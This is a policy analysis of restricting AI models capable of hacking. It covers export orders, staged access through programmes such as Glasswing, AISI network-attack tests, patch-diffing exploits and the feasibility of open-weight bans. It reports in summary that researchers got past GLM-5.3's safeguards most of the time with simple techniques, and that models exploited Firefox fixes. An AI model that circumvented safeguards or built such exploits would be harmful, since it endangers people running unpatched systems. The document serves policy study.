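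In July, Congressman Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward if the review was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That implied threat makes the review voluntary mostly in name. Even after Lutnick withdrew the controls, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5.

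In November the Commerce Department published a general rule, but it concerns chips and does not set a standard for when the government may withdraw a model. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to firms based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, even if the data centre is elsewhere. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It closes a gap in the chip controls, since a Chinese company could otherwise rent access abroad to chips it was not allowed to buy.

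### What 18 days can show about controls

The June order showed that the government could get a hosted model withdrawn worldwide in less than five hours. Withdrawing it from only some people was much harder. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, and when officials allowed Mythos 5 back, they named the organisations that could use it. A permanent rule based on nationality would have pushed Anthropic to collect proof of identity from its users. Customers had already lost some privacy before the order, because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses.

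The case is poor evidence about safety. Attackers had other models throughout, the public had barely started using Fable 5, and a break-in that didn't happen because a model was offline can't be observed. Eighteen days is also too short for companies to redesign their products around a rule, which is how the encryption controls did much of their damage. The nearest equivalent to such a redesign is Fable 5's stricter classifier, which applies to Americans and foreigners alike. Anthropic can loosen it on its own servers at any time, whereas the export ciphers of the 1990s remained on other people's machines for more than fifteen years.

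## Does restricting AI that can hack hurt defenders more than attackers?

The June order was too short to answer this, but Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their best hacking models for much longer, so the months from April to December 2026 are more informative. A restriction helps defenders if most of the people who can repair software still get the model and attackers have to wait a long time for an equal one. It hurts defenders if it continues after attackers have caught up. In 2026 attackers waited about five months for something comparable to Mythos Preview. During that time, defenders with early access found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them.

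### What each side gains from the same model

A company that makes software owns the code, so it can run the model on a new version before release and fix the flaws it finds. It can also protect many people at once. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, about 200 million users are safe from it as soon as they update, and an attacker who later finds the same flaw can't use it against them.

But an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, and many people patch late or never. In July 2026 WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, released a fix for a serious flaw, and a large share of sites installed it automatically. Searchlight Cyber, the company that found the flaw, reports that millions of sites stayed vulnerable and that attacks soon followed. Old flaws remain useful to attackers for years. SecuriTricks' *9 Year-Old PHP Vulnerability Keeps Swinging* (2026) counts more than 80,000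 attempts within 30 days to exploit a flaw published in 2017.

A model that is good at finding bugs helps people who write software much more than people who run it. Programmers need to find flaws, while a hospital or a town council mostly needs to install other people's fixes.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented because nobody knows the real values. Suppose a new model reveals a serious flaw in every system, and the number of unpatched systems halves every 30 days once their owners have the model. A system is exposed while it is unpatched and attackers have the model. If everyone gets the model on day 0, systems are exposed for an average of 30 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 43 days.

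Now suppose that selected owners get the model on day 0, and everyone else, including attackers, gets it on day 90. By then the selected owners' share of unpatched systems has halved three times, to an eighth. Their average exposure is therefore an eighth of 43.3 days, or about 5.4 days. The other owners still face 43.3 days. If the selected owners have 20 percent of all systems, the overall average is 0.2 × 5.4 + 0.8 × 43.3, or about 36 days. If they have 80 percent, it is about 13 days.

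Defenders fare worse if attackers get an equal model on day 30 while the remaining owners wait until day 90. The selected owners have patched only half their systems by day 30, so their systems are exposed for an average of 22 days. The other owners can't start patching until 60 days after the attackers get the model, and patching then takes the usual average of 43 days, so their average exposure is 103 days.

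| Average days of exposure per system (invented numbers) | Selected owners have 20% of systems | Selected owners have 80% of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model on day 0 | 43 | 43 |
| Attackers and other owners get it on day 90 | 36 | 13 |
| Attackers get it on day 30, other owners on day 90 | 87 | 38 |
| Attackers and other owners get it on day 30 | 39 | 26 |

The longer attackers have to wait for the model, the more the selected owners can patch before attackers have it. Coverage also matters because the other owners get no head start and lose every day they wait after attackers have the model. With 20 percent coverage and a 90-day restriction, staged access beats open release only if attackers have to wait until about day 81. With 80 percent coverage, a wait until about day 22 is enough.

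The last row shows how a provider can avoid the worst outcome. If the provider opens the model to all owners as soon as attackers have an equally capable one, staged access is never worse than open release in this example, whatever the coverage. But a provider may not know when attackers have such a model, especially if they stole the provider's own.

The example is also too pessimistic in assuming that owners need the model to patch their systems. Firefox users didn't need Mythos Preview, because Mozilla had it. Giving a few well-chosen software makers access can therefore help protect a large share of the world's computers.

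### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners with that in mind. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this approach "differential access". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, about six weeks into the programme, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The programme later took in about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

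Anthropic says Mythos Preview searched over 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those. About 91 percent were real flaws, and 62 percent were in fact high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

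At the pace in the invented example, owners would patch nearly two-thirds of their systems in six weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic reported many of the 530 flaws well after the programme began, and maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw. It still suggests that much of the head start passed while flaws were waiting to be fixed. Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said when it expanded the programme that it would shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the repairs installed.

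Companies did better with their own code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to change their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Supporters of wide access can fairly cite this figure, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.7 did more good than Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not say how severe those flaws were or how many flaws its Glasswing partners had patched in their own products.

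Outsiders can check little of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier finds "something fishy" in the low number of patches and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic replies that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but people then have to take the figure of ten thousand on trust. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger after five months and reported many discrepancies, although it considers AI tools extremely useful for finding bugs.

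### Were the restricted models really better?

If the public already had models as good as Mythos Preview, the selected defenders got no head start. Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. As jc-aiwiki notes in a summary of the review, the jump in reported flaws could have come partly from spending on the search, which rose sharply at the same time.

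If Epoch AI is right, keeping Mythos Preview from the public hurt defenders less than critics think, because they could find many of the same flaws with publicly available models. It hurt attackers more, because a flaw is useless to them until they can exploit it. Defenders still lost something, since they also use exploits in testing. But the Glasswing partners would also have had a smaller advantage than the ten thousand flaws suggest.

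The models have improved a great deal since then. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute then spent five months on a harder one called Zero Energy, with the help of the security firm SpecterOps. The new network had stronger protections, and its builders had not planted a way in, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

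| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The AISI result therefore suggests what someone with an unrestricted copy could do to a decently protected company that isn't watching its network, and most companies are probably no better protected than that.

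The same ability would let a company's own staff look for security holes before attackers do, and $168 is far less than a human penetration tester charges. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several leading models to search a staging copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including a setting that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

### How long attackers had to wait

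In mid-August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face had used to analyse its break-in. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but did worse than both at developing exploits.

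Z.ai itself used a short form of staged access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company gave the model to selected security partners two weeks before publishing the weights. At the pace in the invented example, owners could patch about 28 percent of their systems in that time.

That was less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview because both can build a complete exploit without help. Its writers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August was January or February, when Mythos Preview had not yet appeared, so GLM-5.3 may not have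 been quite its equal.

AISI's tests of earlier open models, reported by The Decoder, put the delay at about four months on some tasks and seven on a simulated network attack. AISI had measured six to ten months in 2025. If the delay keeps shrinking, staged access will give defenders less time. After Z.ai released a cheaper version of GLM-5.3, the blog jyn.dev concluded that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, were running out of time.

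Z.ai built safeguards into GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers conclude that releasing GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people can do, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

An open release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, so it is less harmful than the worst case in the invented example, where for 60 days attackers have a model that most owners cannot get. That could happen if criminals stole a hosted model's weights, or if a hostile government built a strong model and kept it secret.

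### Repairs that show attackers where to look

Open-source projects usually publish a fix in their code before users receive it in an update. Anyone who studies the change in the meantime can work out what the flaw was. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median gap of 19 days for a set of Firefox fixes. That is quick compared with the weeks or months companies often take to deal with flaws in their own systems.

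In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Epoch AI's Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws during that gap. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model only what was public at release and allowed it 48 hours. It produced a working attack on every version. The fastest took 12 hours, and each cost about $1,000 in computing.

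The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with little money, but they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and early trials. An amateur could not easily repeat that, although one group could do the preparation and share it. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the team reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after the team spent about another $100,000.

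Ament and colleagues take no position on whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. But their result weakens one assumption behind staged access, that a flaw becomes less dangerous once a defender has found it. If maintainers publish hundreds of repairs and users install them slowly, attackers with a good model get hundreds of hints about flaws they can still exploit. The researchers advise keeping security repairs private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates, but a week is still longer than GLM-5.3 needed.

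### PHP2Shell

In October, researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let a stranger take over a server and had been in the public code for years. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that advanced AI found them before attackers did.

News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. Security companies saw the first attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, and PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Many website operators took their sites offline that day as a precaution. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) says that AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the fixes.

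The maintainers even patched some versions of PHP that they no longer supported, but millions of servers remained vulnerable, according to the threat-tracking service OffSeq. OffSeq also lists confirmed attacks, including break-ins to devices made by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Arghire reports that mass activity against the flaws began shortly after the fixes came out. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted.

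Supporters of wide access can point out that defenders with AI found flaws that people had missed for years. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about seven weeks, and there is no sign that attackers had used it to find the flaws first. Supporters of staged access can answer that a few people had the information early and the trouble began when it leaked. Both accounts fit what happened, and under either policy, owners who weren't paying attention would have left their servers without the update.

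### Lambert's prediction

A few weeks before PHP2Shell, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models on the blog Interconnects, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but only by accelerating existing trends. The evidence was GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered as capable as Mythos and which had been public for over a month with little visible effect.

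After PHP2Shell and a string of other serious flaws, people called the month "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the prediction but was "nervous about it". Lambert no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability.

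Lambert still thought some of the April warnings were exaggerated. One came from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin answers the title's question "50/50".

The experience with GLM-5.3 is weaker support for Lambert than it seems. The prediction was about a leak in April, when almost nobody had begun repairing the flaws that such models can find. GLM-5.3 arrived after Glasswing's partners had worked on those flaws for more than four months. A quiet September fits both Lambert's claim that these models are tolerable and Anthropic's claim that the head start worked. Victims can also take months to notice a break-in, so a few weeks without bad news is weak evidence that little harm was done.

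### Saxe's case for wide access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restrictions leave everyone less safe. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before release. They are also losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so they gain less from AI. He adds that attackers avoid hosted models, where the provider would watch and block them, and can use open-weight models that are only a few months behind. Restricting hosted models would therefore mainly limit defenders.

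The point about skilled attackers is sound, but unskilled attackers are much more numerous and have the most to gain from a model that supplies the expertise. Some attackers do use hosted models. Saxe cites reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft to show that AI has so far mostly improved existing kinds of attack, and those companies know this partly because they catch attackers using their services. Saxe wrote the post on 1 July, before GLM-5.3 and PHP2Shell, so the remark that "the sky is not falling" needs newer evidence.

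Saxe and Anthropic disagree less about hosted models than the post's title suggests. Saxe wants these models widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. In May, Anthropic said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, and that it would release Mythos-class models to everyone once it had better ones. It released Fable 5 in June. They disagree mainly about how long to wait and how much the safeguards should block.

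Saxe differs more sharply on open weights. American companies should release stronger ones, Saxe argues, even though this would help attackers, because otherwise much of the democratic world will run its servers with models under the indirect control of the Chinese government. This is a serious worry, but Saxe offers no estimate to show that the danger "dramatically outweighs" the help to attackers. Stronger American open models would also shorten the attackers' wait, which is what makes a head start useful. (Whether a government could stop people from using open weights is a separate problem.)

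Saxe's practical advice is easier to accept. Most networks are open to attack because of missing login checks, old software and accounts with too many privileges. Organisations can fix these problems without the best model, and the fixes help against every kind of attacker.

### When safeguards refuse defenders

Defenders outside the selected groups notice the restrictions mostly when a model refuses to help them. Epoch AI's Firefox study shows why such refusals are hard to avoid. The researchers told GLM-5.3 that their task was a security exercise but otherwise behaved exactly as an attacker would, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. Safeguards strict enough to stop a real attacker would probably have stopped the researchers too, and Mozilla would not have learned from them about the second flaw.

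AI companies try to solve this by checking who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals work without some of the safeguards, and both Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. It reports that in its tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests don't measure how often the model refuses honest users.

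Registration suits a bank with a security department better than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

Since August, people have been able to switch to the open model GLM-5.3 when a hosted model refuses a request. Attackers can do this freely, but some defenders need their employer's permission to use a Chinese model. Those who can switch lose only the difference in ability between the hosted model and the best open one. That difference looked small in August, because GLM-5.3 roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's tests. By December it was large again, at least for breaking into networks. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into an AISI network every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol never got into it.

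## Could open-weight models be banned without inspecting private computers and messages?

Nobody can switch off GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, the way Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, because the copies are on other people's machines. In 2026 officials in Washington and Beijing both discussed restricting open-weight models, and critics expect any ban to end in searches of private computers. That depends on what the ban forbids. For now, a government could stop companies from training open-weight models, publishing the weights or hosting the models for customers, all without looking at anyone's laptop or messages. It couldn't enforce a ban on keeping or running a copy without doing so.

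### Copying and running a trillion-parameter model

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, takes up 500 gigabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit a second, which many homes with fibre have, can transfer that in about 67 minutes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, transferring it would take a little over three hours.

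If everyone with a copy of the smaller model gave it to one new person every 67 minutes, a single copy would become about two million within a day. People share files less often than that, but the calculation shows why nobody can recall a published model.

A network company could not identify an encrypted model file by its content, because well-encrypted weights look like random bits, as do encrypted backups and video calls. The company can still see how much data passes, when, and between which addresses. Five hundred gigabytes is a lot for a household, but the sender can split the file up or send it slowly. At 50 megabits a second, the transfer takes about 22 hours and looks much like a computer backup. People can also carry the file on a pocket-sized drive.

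To recognise the weights, the authorities would therefore have to see them unencrypted, through exceptional access or client-side scanning. Scanning would also be easy to fool, because a simple scanner compares files with the fingerprints of known ones. Rounding the weights from 8 bits to 4 changes nearly the whole file, but the model still works almost as well.

Running the model is harder than copying it. To produce each word, or piece of a word, the computer has to read the weights the model uses for it. Reading all 500 GB from a fast solid-state drive, at 7 GB a second, would take more than a minute per word, so the weights need to be in fast memory. Seven H100 chips, with 80 GB each, would just about hold them and cost about $280,000. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each word, which makes slower and cheaper machines practical. In 2025 Apple began selling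 a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory for about $10,000.

Few people own either, so most users of a model this large reach it through a company that hosts it. A ban on hosting is therefore more effective for larger models, but a criminal group with $10,000 to spend can avoid it.

### Four bans and whom each one affects

| What the law forbids | Whom the authorities have to watch | Effect on encryption and private devices |
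|---|---|---|
| Training models for open release | Large developers, data centres and chip sellers | None, as long as training needs a data centre |
| Publishing the weights | Developers and download sites such as Hugging Face | None, unless the authorities also hunt for leaked copies |
| Hosting or selling the models | Cloud companies, resellers and businesses that build on the models | Little, though rented machines are a grey area |
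| Keeping or running a copy | Anyone with enough memory | Searches of disks, or scanning software on private machines |

Training a model takes the same calculations whether the developer plans to release the weights or keep them private. Inspectors at a data centre therefore can't tell which training runs will end in an open release, so a ban on open-weight training is in practice a condition the government imposes on developers it knows about. A limit on the size of training runs is easier to check, because inspectors can measure size.

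Publication is easy to police because officials can check public download sites and identify the developers with enough money to train a strong model. Leaks are harder to control. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Officials can use a publishing ban to punish leakers and make developers guard their weights better, but the ban doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

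A ban on hosting open-weight models would not require weakening encryption, because hosting companies already decrypt their customers' requests to answer them. Officials could check compliance by buying the service and seeing what it provides. Enforcement is harder when customers rent bare processors and load their own software. The cloud company may not know which model they are running, and a strict ban would push it to look inside machines that customers consider private. The company could instead ask customers to declare what they run, as a bank asks about the source of a deposit, but some would lie.

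Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, cites reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Auditors could enforce that ban on large companies through purchasing records and the threat of fines, without searching private homes. The ban would be disruptive, since Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to an analyst cited in Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*.

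A possession ban needs surveillance only if the government intends to enforce it actively. The government could instead bring charges only when police seize a computer for some other reason. But a ban enforced this way would mainly restrain people who obey laws anyway, such as the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in at their company. People who break into computer networks already risk prison, so police would have to find their copies of the model to take it away from them.

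### Plan A's ban and Scott Alexander's defence of it

Plan A, the proposed US–Chinese agreement, includes a ban on training models for open release. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announced the plan, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would then trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the planners' estimate that sales records and the size of data centres would reveal 98.5 percent of the chips. Companies would keep training AI in the inspected data centres, under a shared limit on its abilities, and after 2030 neither government would let big companies train new open-weight models.

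Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to Plan A, says this involves no surveillance. He says people would have no new open-weight models because the big companies would have stopped making them, and nobody would search for existing copies. He compares the rules to those for prescription drugs such as Xanax, where the government inspects factories and pharmacies and most people never notice.

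The comparison with drug law leaves out possession. Possessing Xanax without a prescription is also a crime, and police search people for drugs. Plan A doesn't make it a crime to possess weights, so Alexander's argument holds for the plan as written. It wouldn't hold if a later government decided that the old copies were too dangerous to let people keep.

Alexander accepts that the ban is "a genuine cost to freedom" but questions how large it would be. The latest open-weight models cost over $100 million to train. If leading models cost $10 billion each in 2030, companies may stop giving them away even without a ban. Plan A would also make developers publish their research, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. The planners expect about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. Alexander is less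 confident, because a government might adopt the ban and drop the duty to publish.

The planners also claim that published research is better than published weights for checking what a model has learned. In the comments on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reader replied that many current methods for examining models need the weights. One planner conceded that outsiders would not see most of the training data directly, which weakens the planners' claim.

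Neither side of that exchange addresses defenders who need to run a model in private. Published research doesn't help a hospital that wants to use its own machines to analyse an attack immediately. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's AI strategy, similarly argues for open weights on the grounds that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they can't send to the provider of a closed model. Under Plan A, these businesses and governments could keep using models from before 2030, but those models would fall further behind newer ones every year.

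### Could people train a strong model without a data centre?

A training ban could be enforced without inspecting private computers only as long as those computers can't do the training. Alexander estimates that the largest decentralised training run so far was about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model's, and it used specialised AI chips in several places, not home computers. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers, which is more than even the Chinese government could recruit in secret.

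*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training runs from decentralised ones. In a distributed run, a company can use several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and inspectors still know whom to ask. In a decentralised run, many separate owners contribute machines, and there may be nobody in charge for a regulator to visit.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025) supports Alexander's 0.1 percent. Machines that train a model together have to keep exchanging what they have learned, and a typical home connection uploads only about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, training a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years if the machines shared everything after every step. Researchers have found that each machine can instead work alone for up to 500 steps and then send a compressed update,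 with a small loss of quality that grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result.

So slow connections no longer rule out large decentralised runs, and the bigger problem is finding enough computers. Decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about 5-fold for leading models. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI thinks the fast growth could last three to six years, so it doesn't expect decentralised training to catch up this decade. Its comparisons include Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, which at its peak could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly what outsiders think GPT-4 needed. A network as large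 as Bitcoin's, which attracts participants by paying them, could do over a hundred times more. Templar, the largest active training network that Epoch AI found, also pays in cryptocurrency, but in December 2025 it was about 300 times smaller than a leading data centre.

Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, was more impressed by the trend. He pointed out in April that much AI policy assumes only a few organisations can gather enough computing power to train a powerful model. He had correctly predicted a decentralised training run with 30 billion parameters by that month, and now predicted one with 70 to 100 billion by the end of the year. In December, Epoch AI reported that a run with 72 billion was under way.

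INTELLECT-2, the run Clark was writing about, exposes a gap in Plan A. Its organisers took an existing open-weight model and improved it by having contributors on three continents generate practice answers, while a smaller group of machines used the best ones to update the weights. This works well over slow connections because the machines that generate answers can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. A ban that doesn't cover existing weights would let people keep improving them this way, at far less cost than training a new model. If open models in 2030 are already good at hacking, stopping new ones will not keep that ability at its 2030 level.

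### Home computers that can't train AI

Better consumer hardware could also be a problem for Plan A. Its planners would act if total production of phones and computers looked likely to reach about twice current levels, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. Governments could then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, which would work like a tax on buyers. Or they could have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't be used to train AI. Alexander thinks the redesign is more likely, and that people could then buy as many of the new chips as they wanted.

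Astral Codex Ten's readers disliked this part most. One builds home computers out of old server parts, which get cheap once companies replace them, and feared having to register them. Another asked how a chip could be made to block AI calculations when graphics use much of the same mathematics. Others answered that AI chips are already so specialised that a regulator could restrict them and leave gaming cards alone. That is true in 2026, when a gaming card has far less memory than an H100 and much slower links to other cards. But the redesign is meant for a future when ordinary hardware is good enough, and by then restricting only AI chips may not be enough.

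Nvidia tried a milder restriction in 2021, when it began selling gaming cards that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half the normal speed, so that gamers could get hold of them. By May 2022, free mining software could bypass the limit completely. A government would try harder than Nvidia, which only wanted to steer customers, but owners would still have the advantage of controlling the machine that the software runs on.

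Alexander is right that neither a production cap nor a redesigned chip involves watching anyone. Neither would affect encryption. But a computer built to reject one kind of calculation conflicts with the principle that owners may run any program they like, and this restriction would affect everyone who buys a new phone.

### Cheaper training, smaller models and other countries

Alexander's estimates are all for a leading model trained at today's cost. But a government concerned about hacking has to consider any model that hacks well enough to be a threat, whatever its size.

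Training gets cheaper every year. Alexander says that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30 percent a year, which alone would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $17 million in five years. If better methods also halved the computing needed each year, which is slower than recent progress, the run would cost about $500,000. A university department or a successful ransomware gang could afford that. They would still need the chips, and under Plan A nearly all of them would be in inspected data centres. Without such an agreement, a ban on training would by then have to cover thousands of organisations instead of a few dozen.

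Home computers take longer to become a threat. If the computing needed for training halves every year, it falls to about a thousandth in ten years, so Plan A's 5 to 10 percent of all phones and computers would become 0.005 to 0.01 percent. If the world has eight billion such devices, that is 400,000 to 800,000. Criminals have secretly taken over that many machines before, though mostly to send spam or overload websites, which is far easier to coordinate than training.

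Smaller models matter more in the near future because they change who can run a model, not just who can train one. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models already run on personal devices. These models are much weaker than GLM-5.3, but developers keep fitting more ability into fewer parameters. Once a dangerous model fits on a laptop, a ban on hosting it will no longer affect most of the people who want it.

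Foreign developers are the most immediate problem for an American ban. Hedlin points out that most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alexander concedes that a US ban on serving such models would not be very effective, while a Chinese ban on producing them would be. If both countries stopped producing these models, a third could continue, though it would need many chips from factories that the US and China control or influence. Plan A's ban therefore depends on China's consent, and China's policy has been changing quickly.

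### Policy in Washington and Beijing

American law has mostly not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights but exempted weights that were already public. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's reason, that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration withdrew the rule that spring, and its *AI Action Plan* told agencies to encourage open weights.

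According to Alexander, the US chip rules of January 2026, which govern certain sales to China, require customers to promise not to disclose the weights of any AI trained on the chips without informing the US government. This isn't a ban, and it doesn't apply to models trained on Chinese chips. But it shows how a government can put conditions on publication without involving the people who download a model.

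Khawam (2026) makes a similar argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published in Lawfare in September. Khawam writes that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. In *Where the Weight Lies*, published in Lawfare in November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect countries that want AI under their own control. Those countries have the most to lose from a publishing ban, since few of them could train replacement models.

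After the reports of a possible American ban in July, Dario Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that bans would not address his main fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI. A ban on open weights would not stop such a government from building a model and keeping it to itself. Amodei's praise does not settle what should happen to open-weight models with dangerous capabilities, which are the ones at issue here.

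China has moved further towards restricting publication, although its companies have gained most from it. President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference on 17 July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Earlier that month the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the options went as far as barring public release. In August *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging compromise in which companies would release basic models freely, the government would review leading ones before release, and the most sensitive would stay inside China.

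On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft exempts anything already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. The draft also doesn't cover foreigners' use of hosted models through websites and apps. The American order of June instead cut off a hosted model and left open models available to download. The Chinese approach makes more sense as security policy, because a provider can still monitor the users of a hosted model and cut them off.

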